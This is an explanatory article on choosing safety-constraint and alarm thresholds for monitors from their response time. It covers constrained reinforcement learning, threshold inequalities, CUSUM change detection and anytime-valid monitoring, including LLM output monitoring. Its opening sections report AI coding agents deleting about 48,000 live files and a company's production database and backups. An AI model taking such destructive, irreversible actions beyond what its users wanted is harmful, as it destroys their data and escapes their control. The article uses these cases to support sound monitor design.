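# Choosing constraint thresholds from the time a safety monitor needs to intercept a bad trajectory

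## Safety limits, monitors and response time

A safety constraint on an automated system usually contains a number, such as the minimum distance between a robot arm and a person, the most a software agent may spend, or the total penalty a learning program may accumulate in training. Often another program or a human operator also monitors the system and can halt it. The system keeps running while the monitor responds, so a sound value for the constraint depends on how quickly the monitor can act. Engineers can derive the value from that response time, but in research on safe machine learning they more often pick it by hand.

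In one example from September 2026, a software developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 live working files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covered the story, but the account is the developer's own and the post has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had ordered eleven repair jobs on a collection of software for analysing stock-options data, all to run on copies. Ten went smoothly. The eleventh rebuilt a test copy containing 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to another place on the disk, here the live files. The agent's cleanup followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files, of which the developer wanted only some 7,300 gone. It also deleted the file contents stored in Git, the version-control system, so the developer could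 not restore the files from it.

Suppose that a second program had been watching the disk, with the power to kill the agent's process. After how many lost files should it have acted? The live files vanished at an average of about 468 per second. Say the developer could have rebuilt 5,000 of them from other sources but no more, and say the watching program needs four seconds to read the log, reach a decision and stop the process. In those four seconds another 1,870 or so files disappear. The program therefore has to act by the time the count reaches about 3,130. (The 5,000 files and the four seconds are invented for the illustration. An average is also not an upper bound: if the deletions came in faster bursts, the program would have to act earlier.)

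A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions a system passes through, in this example the successive contents of the disk and the agent's commands. The *monitor* is the program or person outside the controlled system that watches it and can stop or redirect it. The *harm limit*, x_lim, is the value of the watched quantity at which unacceptable harm begins, here 5,000 live files. The *alarm threshold*, τ, is the measured value at which the monitor starts to intervene, and the *response time*, H, is the time from crossing that threshold until the system is safe. The *safety margin* is the gap between the alarm threshold and the harm limit, which must be at least as large as the amount the quantity can change during the response time. *Lead time* is the time from the alarm until the quantity would reach the harm limit if nobody intervened. With the alarm at 3,130 files, the lead time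 is four seconds, which only just covers the response time.

A threshold's usefulness depends on what the monitor counts. The cleanup had about 7,300 legitimate deletions to make, so a monitor that counted every deletion and fired at 3,130 could have interrupted the job even if the agent had touched no live files. A monitor that traced each path to its real location and counted only files outside the test copy would normally read zero.

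Some harms happen in a single step, so there is no intermediate amount of damage at which to set an alarm. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a single call to the company's cloud provider deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. A safeguard against this kind of harm has to act on the request before it runs.

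### The constrained Markov decision process

The alarm threshold is part of the monitor, but the controlled system can also have its own limit. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, researchers usually express that limit using a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework they credit to Altman (1999).

A Markov decision process describes a system that moves in steps. At step t the system is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. It receives a reward r, and then passes to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy, π, is the rule by which it picks actions. The constrained version adds a cost c, a second signal that records unsafe behaviour, and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit d:

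maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

E stands for the average over all trajectories the policy might produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and some versions leave it out. The number d is the *constraint limit*.

A limit on expected cost can allow a very large loss in a single job. Suppose the cost is 1 for each live file deleted, there is no discounting, and d is 10 files per job. An agent that completes 4,821 jobs without loss and destroys 48,218 files in the next one has an average cost just under 10, so it satisfies the constraint. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) object that the framework usually permits some positive average cost, which does not fit a hard requirement such as never colliding.

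### The monitor's number and the system's number

Response time can determine the alarm threshold, as it did for the deleted files, but it can also determine the limit on the system itself. For example, a mobile robot's sensors might detect a person at 1.5 metres, while its monitor needs two seconds from alarm to standstill. The alarm can't come any earlier because the sensors have no greater range, so the robot's speed must be limited instead. At speeds up to 0.75 metres per second, the robot travels no more than 1.5 metres in the two seconds and stops before contact.

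A learned policy may not keep exactly to its limit. If testing shows that the robot exceeds its permitted speed by up to 0.15 metres per second, the designer should set the limit at 0.6 metres per second, so that the monitor can still stop the robot in time when it breaches the limit. The limit therefore depends on what the monitor can stop, and need not be the point at which harm starts.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) trains a simulated two-legged runner under a rule that hands control to a backup policy when an action looks too risky compared with the backup's own choice. The runner's settings include an intervention threshold of 0.2 and a separate CMDP threshold of 0.01, and one version of the rule also plans 16 steps ahead. These three figures have no visible connection, but a reader who wanted to fit a slower intervention mechanism would need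 to know how they should change together.

### Limits on states, on accumulated cost and on probability

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. For choosing a threshold, these fall into three groups, depending on whether the threshold limits the state at each moment, the accumulated cost, or the probability of a violation.

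A limit on a state applies at every step. It may be constant or change with time, as a speed limit does along a road. Response time is most directly relevant to this kind of limit, because a distance or speed approaches its limit at a rate that one can compare with the monitor's delay.

A limit on accumulated cost applies to the whole trajectory, and the cost is often defined by a limit on states. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, an agent incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit or leaves a permitted region, and a separate budget caps the total. The speed limit determines which steps count as unsafe, and the budget limits how many of them the agent may take.

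A trajectory's total cost does not show when its unsafe steps occurred. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) illustrate this in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* with two trajectories of similar total cost, one with a longest unbroken run of eight unsafe steps and the other with a longest run of three. They propose measuring the longest run as a share of the trajectory's length, because they consider prolonged violation more harmful than a few scattered lapses. A monitor that needs five steps to respond can cut the run of eight short by three steps, but the run of three ends before it can act. Whether the unsafe steps before the monitor can respond are tolerable depends on the harm limit and cannot be judged from the total cost.

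The third group caps a probability. A joint chance constraint caps the probability of entering any unsafe state during the whole trajectory. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) caps a discounted probability of future violation, estimated by a learned function called a safety critic. *Safety by Design* (2026) caps the probability, for each decision, that the cost actually incurred, rather than the average cost, exceeds a known threshold. A probability cap means little unless the period it covers is stated, because a 1% chance of violation per decision becomes a 63% chance of at least one violation over 100 independent decisions.

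Some limits can be converted from one group to another. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Holding that expected number to 0.05 guarantees at most a 5% chance of any violation. A limit of 5 unsafe steps, the value in Eckel and colleagues' experiments, guarantees nothing about the probability, since a probability is never above 1. None of these conversions takes the monitor into account, because a violation counts the same whether the monitor stops it early or it runs on to an injury.

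### Where the numbers come from

Most of this literature starts from a limit that somebody has already chosen. Ganai and colleagues call the CMDP threshold "manually chosen" and note that it often takes much tuning. In Luo and colleagues' method, the risk level at which a recovery policy takes over is a "user-specified hyperparameter". Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the standard problem as having a predefined threshold. Even when the limit changes during training, it tends to move towards a fixed value. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a looser limit so the agent can explore, then tightens it step by step to a d given in advance.

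When researchers explain their choice of limit, the reason may have little to do with harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) sets each task's cost threshold in proportion to its difficulty, to keep comparisons between algorithms informative. When its experiments used a single threshold of 20 on every task, returns on two tasks, Push and Button, fell to near zero for all methods, and the methods became impossible to tell apart. *CRAX* likewise uses the safety bound to make tasks harder or easier.

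A paper that compares algorithms for satisfying a limit can reasonably take the limit from elsewhere. In deployment, however, an engineer can't tell from a threshold of 20 tuned on a benchmark whether 25 would be dangerous or 10 needlessly strict, because nothing ties a unit of cost to an injury or to the seconds available for preventing one. If a slow human monitor replaces a fast automatic one, the tuned threshold stays the same even though the risk has changed.

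A few papers partly derive their thresholds. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, takes a total budget as given and sets the limit for each step by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left, then tightens that limit in dense or fast-changing traffic. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, the limit before tightening starts at 0.1 and drops to about 0.06 if the agent uses 5 in the first 20 steps. In four simulated driving environments, the method cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. But the baseline was a policy with no safety filter, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that reduction a well-chosen fixed threshold would have achieved.

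*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that lowers the permitted risk when it predicts that the learner cannot adapt quickly enough to a changing environment. Users must still choose the starting threshold and how strongly to tighten it. The method accounts for how fast the learner adapts, not how long a monitor takes to respond.

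Zuo and He (2025) argue in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* that the entire CMDP literature assumes thresholds can be defined in advance, and that this assumption fails when, for example, an autonomous car enters an unfamiliar area. Their algorithm estimates the thresholds from experience, but at each step the environment has to supply a noisy sample of the threshold, which is the value a designer lacks.

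For robot safety, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) separates thresholds that can be derived by analysis from those that must be set from observation. Separation distances and timing deadlines can be derived. The rate at which human takeovers become abnormal has to be observed, since it depends on the site, the mix of tasks and the people at work. Sensor calibration drift can involve both, with analysis giving the allowable error and operating data giving the warning level below it. Keeping the two kinds of threshold separate lets staff who are tired of nuisance alarms see which limits they must not loosen to reduce the number of alarms. The minimum lead time can be derived from the time the system takes to reach a safe state, the detector's delay and, where a person has to respond, that person's response time.

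## Deriving the alarm level from the rate of change and the response time

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a nuclear reactor's automatic protection to be set to act early enough to correct an abnormal situation before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. A parallel rule also accepts manual action. The rules specify the result, but engineers still have to calculate the setting that achieves it.

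*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives a general formula for the alarm level. It uses the harm limit x_lim, the response time H, and three other figures. The *rate bound*, ρ, is the fastest the watched quantity can move toward the harm limit during the response. The measurement error, ε, is the most a reading can fall below the true value. The highest normal reading, x_normal, is the largest value the monitor records when nothing is wrong.

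### The threshold inequality

Consider the moment when the reading reaches the alarm threshold, τ. Readings can be too low by up to ε, so the true value may already be τ + ε. The quantity then keeps rising until the system is safe. That takes at most H, during which the quantity can gain at most ρH, so its true value never exceeds τ + ε + ρH. This sum has to stay within the harm limit, which gives

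τ ≤ x_lim − ε − ρH

The safety margin must therefore be at least ε + ρH. If the monitor takes readings at intervals, the quantity may cross the threshold just after one reading and go unnoticed until the next, so H must include the time between readings.

In the deleted-files example, the threshold of about 3,130 assumed an exact count. If the log could lag up to 200 files behind the disk, the monitor would have to act at about 2,930.

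A very low threshold always satisfies the inequality, even if the alarm then never stops sounding. The paper therefore adds a second condition, that the threshold must lie above the highest normal reading:

x_normal < τ ≤ x_lim − ε − ρH

The paper's example is a robot's localisation error, the distance between its calculated and real positions. In a warehouse robot, this error can grow over several days as dust collects on a laser sensor. Suppose the error is normally at most 0.10 m, grows by at most 0.02 m a day, and becomes unacceptable at 0.50 m. If maintenance takes seven days, the error can grow by 0.14 m before the work is finished. Ignoring measurement error, the alarm must therefore sound by the time the error reaches 0.36 m. Any threshold above 0.10 m and up to 0.36 m avoids alarms at normal error levels and leaves enough time for maintenance.

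Measurement error narrows this range from both ends. If readings can be off by 0.03 m in either direction, the lowest usable threshold rises to 0.13 m, because a harmless localisation error of 0.10 m may register as that much, and the highest safe threshold drops to 0.33 m.

For a quantity that becomes dangerous as it falls, such as battery charge, the inequality reverses. Suppose a robot must never drop below 10% charge, uses at most half a percentage point per minute, and needs 20 minutes to reach its charger. If its gauge can read up to three points too high, the alarm threshold must be at least 23%, which is the 10% limit plus three points for gauge error and ten for the journey.

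In a system with several layers of protection, each layer needs its own threshold. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which language-model agents help operate a chemical process, an abnormal condition may first raise an alarm, then activate an interlock (an automatic protective device), and finally stop the plant if the process keeps deteriorating. Engineers can set such thresholds by working backwards from the harm limit. Suppose the pressure in a tank must stay below 10 bar and can rise by at most 0.2 bar per minute. An interlock that takes half a minute to work must trigger at 9.9 bar. If an operator needs ten minutes to correct the fault before the interlock triggers, the operator's alarm must sound at 7.9 bar.

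Alarms in *OperAItor* sound at one level and clear at a lower one, so that they don't switch on and off repeatedly near the threshold. If the tank's alarm sounds at 7.9 bar and clears only below 7.6 bar, the pressure must be able to fall below 7.6 bar in normal operation, or the alarm may stay on after the fault is gone. Acknowledging an alarm does not change the pressure, so the operator's ten minutes must include time to correct the fault as well as to notice it.

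### When no threshold works

Now suppose the robot's localisation error can grow by 0.08 m a day, while maintenance still takes seven days. The error can increase by 0.56 m in that time, which is more than the whole 0.50 m limit. The inequality gives a highest threshold of −0.06 m, a reading that can never occur. A usable threshold exists only if

x_normal < x_lim − ε − ρH

Solving for H gives the longest tolerable response time:

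H < (x_lim − ε − x_normal) / ρ

In the example, the localisation error can grow by 0.40 m from its normal maximum before it reaches the harm limit. This takes 20 days at 0.02 m a day and five days at 0.08 m a day. The response has to be at least slightly shorter than the time available, because a response of exactly five days at the faster rate would require an alarm at 0.10 m, which is within the normal range. A seven-day response is easily short enough at the slower rate but too long at the faster one. If the operator can verify a three-day response, the highest safe threshold at the faster rate is 0.26 m.

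An engineer can calculate the longest tolerable response time before choosing a threshold or even a monitor. If that time is four seconds, for instance, there is no point in designing an alarm for a technician who has to walk over to the machine.

When no threshold meets both conditions, adjusting the alarm until it stops being a nuisance may leave too little time to respond. With a growth rate of 0.08 m a day and a seven-day response, a threshold of 0.15 m, just above the normal range, would keep the alarm quiet in ordinary use. But the localisation error could pass the 0.50 m limit about 4.4 days after the alarm sounded and reach 0.71 m by the time maintenance was complete. Lowering the threshold to zero wouldn't solve the problem, because the alarm would sound all the time and the error could still reach the limit in 6.25 days.

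*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* treats an empty range as a problem with the design. The remedy is to slow the growth, shorten the response or narrow the conditions in which the system operates. With a seven-day response, for example, the localisation error would have to grow by less than about 0.057 m a day. A cover that kept dust off the sensor might achieve this, but more frequent cleaning might not, because it can remove dust without changing how quickly the error grows between cleanings.

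An engineer can sometimes shorten the response without speeding up repairs, because H ends when the system is safe. A robot might slow down or switch to another method of finding its position as soon as the alarm sounds, then wait for a technician. If testing shows that the robot can operate safely in that mode for the full seven days, H is the time it takes to change mode. If slowing down only makes a collision less severe, the engineer still has to check whether the remaining risk is acceptable until the repair.

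Narrowing the robot's use can change either the growth rate or the harm limit. Keeping it out of dusty areas may slow the growth. Restricting it to wide aisles may raise the harm limit. If a localisation error of 0.80 m were harmless there, the highest safe threshold would be 0.24 m, even at the faster rate and with a seven-day response.

The highest normal reading can be hard to establish for a new system because normal readings only accumulate once it is operating. The paper suggests basing a conservative initial level on the most similar validated system, with evidence that its data apply to the new site. The operator can instead run a supervised pilot in which the alarm only records what it would have done, while independent protection keeps the system safe. Underestimating the highest normal reading causes false alarms, while underestimating the rate bound makes alarms come too late.

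### The required lead time

The inequality can also be expressed in terms of lead time. If the alarm sounds at τ and nobody intervenes, the quantity takes at least

(x_lim − ε − τ) / ρ

to reach the harm limit. The required minimum lead time is H, so this figure must be at least H. At a growth rate of 0.02 m a day, an alarm at 0.36 m gives the required seven days, and one at 0.20 m gives 15.

A threshold set at the harm limit itself gives no lead time. The paper also proposes a combined alarm score for robots, covering their distance from people, control delays, human interventions and calibration error. The score stays at zero until at least one of these crosses its threshold, so the paper notes that advance warning has to come from elsewhere. The score can still rise early enough to be useful if its thresholds already include a safety margin.

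Lead time is difficult to measure in normal operation, because a successful response prevents the event that would show how much time was available. Suppose a monitor has raised 20 alarms, technicians have responded to all of them, and no robot has reached its harm limit. The alarms may have come early enough, or the localisation errors may have been about to level off on their own. Looking only at cases in which a robot did reach the limit would not show which, because the response failed in all of them.

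For this reason, the paper requires lead time to be judged against how the quantity would have changed without a response, using a justified prediction or a controlled test. For example, engineers could put dust on the sensor of a robot in a closed area, ignore the alarm at 0.36 m and time how long the localisation error takes to reach 0.50 m. If it took five days, the error would have grown by an average of 0.028 m a day, which would disprove the assumed bound of 0.02 m a day. If it took ten days, the bound would have held in that test, though a different kind of dust might still make the error grow faster.

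The paper also recommends reviewing incidents from ordinary operation and reporting the false alarm rate, the number of missed detections, the lead time and the time to complete the response. A record with no missed detections is weak evidence by itself, because an operator who relies on the monitor to find faults may never learn about the ones it missed.

### Exponential growth

A constant rate bound is unsuitable for quantities that grow faster as they get larger. Suppose malicious software is spreading through a company's network, and the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes. If there are τ infected machines when the alarm sounds, there will be τ · 2^(H/D) after a response time of H, where D is the doubling time. Keeping this number within the harm limit requires

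τ ≤ x_lim · 2^(−H/D)

Say the company can cope with at most 1,000 infected machines. A response time of 30 minutes allows three doublings, so the alarm must sound at 1,000 divided by 8, or 125 machines. A response time of 60 minutes allows six doublings, which lowers the threshold to about 16. The table compares these thresholds with those for an infection that spreads at a constant ten machines per minute.

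| Response time | Highest threshold, constant growth of 10 per minute | Highest threshold, doubling every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 900 | 500 |
| 30 minutes | 700 | 125 |
| 60 minutes | 400 | about 16 |
| 90 minutes | 100 | about 2 |

With constant growth, each extra ten minutes of response time lowers the threshold by 100 machines. With exponential growth, each extra ten minutes halves it, so a slow response requires the monitor to detect very small numbers of infected machines, and measurement error matters more. If a scan can miss up to 20 infected machines, the threshold for a 30-minute response falls from 125 to 105, which may still be workable. For a 60-minute response, the threshold is only 16 before subtracting those 20, so there is no usable threshold.

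When measurement error is negligible, the longest tolerable response time is

H < D · log₂(x_lim / x_normal)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the highest normal reading and the harm limit. If scans normally report up to 20 machines because of false detections, the limit of 1,000 is about 5.6 doublings away, so the response must take less than about 56 minutes. Raising the harm limit tenfold, to 10,000 machines, would add only 33 minutes. If the number doubled every 20 minutes instead, the available time would double to about 113 minutes.

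Extrapolating from the current growth rate can badly overestimate the time left. At 125 infected machines, the number rises by about 8.7 per minute. A straight-line forecast at that rate puts the 1,000th infection about 101 minutes away, but exponential growth reaches it in 30. An engineer could instead use the fastest rate on the way to the limit of 1,000, about 69 machines per minute. This would be safe, but it allows for more than 2,000 new infections over 30 minutes, so the constant-rate formula would give no usable threshold even though 125 works.

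A more general method is to trace the fastest credible trajectory backwards from the harm limit by the response time. The value at that point, minus the measurement error, is the highest safe threshold. This gives the linear formula for steady growth and the exponential one for a constant doubling time. It also works for a braking vehicle, whose speed changes during the response.

The exponential threshold is also more sensitive to errors in the assumed growth rate. If the number of infected machines doubles every eight minutes, growth is 25% faster than assumed. An alarm at 125 with a 30-minute response would then allow about 1,680 infections, 68% over the limit. In the robot example, growth 25% faster than assumed would be 0.025 m a day instead of 0.02 m. With an alarm at 0.36 m and a seven-day response, the localisation error would reach 0.535 m, 7% over the limit.

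### Testing the assumptions

The calculation holds only if the rate stays within the assumed bound until the response is complete. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* cautions that a rate estimated from limited observations is not a worst case. With a four-second response, bursts of 1,000 deletions per second would lower the threshold from 3,130 deleted files to 1,000.

Using the highest recorded rate is better than using the average, but future rates can still exceed it. Suppose engineers record how much a robot's localisation error grows each week for 30 weeks and use the largest figure as ρ. Even if conditions stay the same and the weeks are independent, there is a 63% chance that the growth in at least one of the next 52 weeks will exceed ρ. The largest of all 82 values is equally likely to fall in any week, and 52 of those weeks are still to come. Records from normal operation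 may also contain few examples of the faults that the alarm is meant to catch.

A physical limit can provide a stronger bound. A tank with no other inlet can't fill faster than its pump can deliver water, whatever the control software does. Engineers might test the robot's sensor in the heaviest dust the site could plausibly produce, but they would then need to show that real conditions can't be worse.

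Two measurements cannot establish a bound on the rate of change. The paper also gives the example of a robot whose control cycle has a deadline of 100 milliseconds. In the first assessment, 99% of cycles finish within 60 milliseconds. In a later assessment, 99% finish within 88 milliseconds, so the margin has shrunk from 40 milliseconds to 12. A straight line through the two results would predict a missed deadline before the next assessment. The paper treats the smaller margin as a reason to investigate and not as a prediction of when the robot will fail, partly because the robot may have been doing different work in the two periods. An engineer might still reasonably restrict the robot while finding out what changed.

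Some changes are too abrupt for any finite rate bound to cover. The paper describes a camera update that raises a robot's control delay from 72 to 128 milliseconds, past the 100-millisecond deadline. No alarm set between 72 and 100 milliseconds could give advance warning, because the delay jumps past that whole range at once. The paper recommends first running such an update without letting it control the robot's movements, then releasing it to a small group of robots and rolling it back if performance falls below preset thresholds.

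If an engineer can bound the size of a jump, the alarm can still allow for it. For a single jump of at most J, the inequality becomes

τ ≤ x_lim − ε − J − ρH

For instance, if a knock to the robot's sensor could instantly add 0.15 m to the localisation error, the threshold in the original example would have to drop from 0.36 to 0.21 m. If it could add 0.30 m, the highest threshold would be 0.06 m. That is below the normal maximum of 0.10 m, so the alarm would go off during normal operation and be unusable. If several jumps could occur during the response, the threshold would have to allow for their combined size. An irreversible jump past the harm limit, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, has to be prevented, because an alarm would come too late.

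A single site can have both gradual and sudden changes. In the paper's hypothetical example, robots work in a building where wireless coverage slowly declines, a cleaning contractor changes products, and a software update alters how long the lift waits for a reply. Regular measurements might reveal the declining coverage in time, and the operator could set a threshold given a justified bound on how fast it declines. The cleaning product changes on a particular day, but its effect on the floor's grip may develop gradually. The lift's behaviour changes at once, so its owner needs to notify the robots' operator before installing the update.

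The response may also not happen as planned. *The race to resolve the boiling water reactor safety limit problem*, by the US advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how analyses of boiling water reactors, which produce steam for their turbines inside the reactor vessel, relied on a response that might not occur. In March 2005, General Electric told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that its computer analyses had not been cautious enough about a sudden loss of pressure. General Electric had assumed that a high water level would trigger automatic shutdowns of the turbine and reactor, which would end the event. Updated studies showed that a reactor could violate one of its four safety limits before another automatic response ended the event. Over more than a decade, the owners of 28 of the 34 such reactors operating in the US got permission to fix the problem.

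An engineer must measure H to the completion of a response that will reliably occur. If the expected response takes 10 seconds but may not activate, and the backup response takes 60 seconds from the same alarm, the threshold has to allow for 60 seconds of growth.

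## What makes up a monitor's response time

The watching program in the deleted-files example needed four seconds to stop the process, a total made up of several delays. The program reads the log at intervals, so it first has to wait for the next reading. It may need further readings before the evidence is strong enough. It then has to decide and send a stop command, which the operating system has to carry out. Even then the system may take time to settle, for instance while the disk finishes deletions already in its queue.

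The table splits the four seconds into these six parts and gives a slowest value for each. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the response | Average (seconds) | Slowest (seconds) | Cause of the slowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next reading | 0.5 | 1.0 | The program reads the log once a second |
| Gathering evidence | 2.0 | 4.0 | The first readings are ambiguous |
| Deciding | 0.8 | 2.0 | The processor is busy |
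| Sending the command | 0.1 | 1.1 | The first message gets lost |
| Stopping the process | 0.2 | 0.5 | The process is slow to exit |
| Settling | 0.4 | 1.4 | The disk has a long queue |
| Total | 4.0 | 10.0 | |

At 468 files per second, the developer loses 4,680 files during a ten-second response, so the program has to act after 320 lost files instead of 3,130 to stay within the limit of 5,000. If it waits until 3,130 files are lost, the total reaches about 7,810.

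A threshold based on the average response time leaves too little time whenever the monitor is slower than average. The stages of a response also tend to slow down together. For example, a runaway cleanup keeps the disk busy, which can delay reading the log, analysing it and stopping the process. Timings from an idle machine don't capture this, so engineers should time the whole response under the load a real incident would create.

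The breakdown is still useful for finding savings. Doubling the speed of the decision saves at most one second of the ten, while a signal clear enough to need two fewer readings saves two. (The parts add up like this only if they follow one another. If the program analyses one reading while it waits for the next, the delays overlap and H is shorter.)

### False alarms and detection delay

Gathering evidence takes time because readings are noisy. A monitor that acts on one odd reading is fast but raises many false alarms. Waiting for more readings reduces false alarms but gives the watched quantity more time to approach the harm limit. Statisticians study this trade-off as sequential change detection, the problem of detecting as quickly as possible that a stream of observations has started to behave differently.

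The classic method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in *Continuous inspection schemes* (1954). *SPC slides 7*, a set of university lecture slides, contrasts it with the older Shewhart chart, which tests each reading separately. The Shewhart chart works well for large, abrupt shifts, but it ignores earlier readings that could help reveal a small, persistent shift.

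CUSUM keeps a running total, S. For each observation x, the monitor compares its probability under faulty behaviour, p₁(x), with its probability under normal behaviour, p₀(x), and updates the total:

S ← max(0, S + ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x)))

The alarm sounds when S reaches a chosen level b. During normal operation the logarithm is negative on average, so S keeps falling back to zero. After a fault the logarithm is positive on average, so S climbs. The average climb per observation is I, the information per observation, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

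*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the two results that connect speed with false alarms. The mean number of observations between false alarms, F, grows in proportion to e^b, while the mean delay after a fault is about b / I. Combining them gives

mean delay ≈ ln(F) / I

At 0.1 nats per observation, the delay is about 92 observations if the monitor is allowed one false alarm every 10,000 observations, and about 138 if it is allowed one every 1,000,000. If the monitor takes one reading a second, the stricter limit reduces false alarms from one every 2.8 hours to one every 11.6 days and adds about 46 seconds of delay. The formula leaves out constant terms, so the difference between the two delays is more reliable than either delay alone.

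A signal of 0.1 nats is weak. If readings follow a normal distribution, a fault that shifts their average by 0.45 standard deviations supplies about this much information. A rule that tested each reading separately, with one false alarm per 10,000 readings, would take about 1,900 readings on average to detect that shift. Doubling the shift would quadruple the information and cut CUSUM's delay from 92 readings to 23.

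Tolerating more false alarms does little to shorten the delay. Accepting one every 100 observations instead of one every 10,000 only halves it, to 46 observations. Larger reductions require a more informative signal or more frequent readings. More frequent readings help only if each adds new information, and reading a slow sensor twice as often may mostly produce repeated values.

In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), Lorden fixed a minimum average time between false alarms and looked for the smallest worst-case expected delay, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. He proved that Page's test approaches this smallest delay as false alarms become rarer. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) credits Moustakides (1986) with showing that the test is exactly optimal under Lorden's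 criterion, even when false alarms are not rare.

Lorden's worst case covers when the fault begins and the readings before it. The delay is still an average over the noise in later readings, so it cannot be used directly in H. With normally distributed readings at 0.1 nats each, a few per cent of faults take more than twice the average time to detect. The optimality result also assumes that the designer knows what faulty readings look like, which is difficult if nobody has seen the fault before.

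In a safety application, the time available for detection is often set first. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, notes that most research fixes the false-alarm rate and minimises the delay, and considers the reverse, fixing the delay and minimising false alarms. Rearranging the formula shows that if the response leaves time for n observations, the mean number of observations between false alarms is roughly e^(nI). At one reading a second and I = 0.1 nats per reading, allowing 100 seconds for detection gives a false alarm about every six hours, while allowing 50 seconds gives one about every two and a half minutes. If operators could not tolerate that many false alarms, the engineer would need a better signal or a slower process.

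### Alarm rules that hold whenever the monitor stops

CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms, so a monitor that runs long enough will raise one. For a job with a definite end, such as a single delivery, a designer may prefer to cap the probability of any false alarm during the job. Repeating an ordinary statistical test does not do this. A test with a 5% error rate, applied to each of 100 independent readings, has a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm.

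An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error guarantee however often the monitor checks and whenever it stops. The monitor keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. At each step it multiplies the score by a factor whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing is wrong. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α when nothing is wrong is at most α. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of going off during a job in which nothing is wrong.

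*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to systems with a barrier certificate. This is a function of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If the function has these properties, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most its starting value. A certificate learned from data may stop holding when conditions change, so the monitor treats persistent rises in the function as evidence against the certificate.

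The paper also varies the alarm threshold over time. For a job of K steps, the threshold at step t is

a^(K−t) / α

where a is a "patience" setting. With a = 1 the threshold stays constant. With a above 1 it starts high and falls, which favours late alarms, and with a below 1 it starts low and rises, which favours early ones. In the benchmark experiments, with 400 steps and α at 5%, the patient threshold fell from about 1,090 to 20 and the impatient one rose from about 7.4 to 20. If the logarithm of the score grew by a steady 0.1 per step from the start, the alarm would come after about 20 steps with the impatient threshold, 30 with the constant one and 64 with the patient one.

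Raising alarms earlier weakens the guarantee on false alarms, whose limit rises from 5% to 13.6% with the impatient setting. Cao and colleagues show that no preset threshold can drop below 1/α at any step and still keep the false-alarm rate within α in every case. On a benchmark with a valid certificate, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 3.5% with the impatient threshold, 0.9% with the constant one and 0.1% with the patient one.

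Another test used a simulated robot arm under a learned policy, with faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand. Without a monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When an alarm stopped the arm, the number fell to 65 with the patient threshold, 40 with the constant threshold and 19 with the impatient threshold. The impatient threshold raised no alarms in fault-free runs.

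In some of the runs that still failed, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm. In one run that the monitor caught, the alarm came at step 154. Without a stop, the same fault took the arm out of the workspace at step 206. That left 52 steps for the rest of the response, so a physical arm that needed 60 steps to receive the command and come to rest could still have left the workspace.

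The false-alarm guarantee applies to each job separately. To limit the chance of any false alarm across 1,000 jobs to 5%, a designer could allow each job a 0.005% chance, which raises the constant threshold from 20 to 20,000. With evidence growing at 0.1 per step, the delay would rise from 30 steps to 99.

### Calibrating an alarm on past runs

Another way to set an alarm threshold is to try different values on labelled past runs. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do this for language models in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. As the model writes, a separate verifier repeatedly scores how likely the output is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. A higher threshold catches more unsafe outputs, so they choose the highest one that keeps false alarms within a chosen limit.

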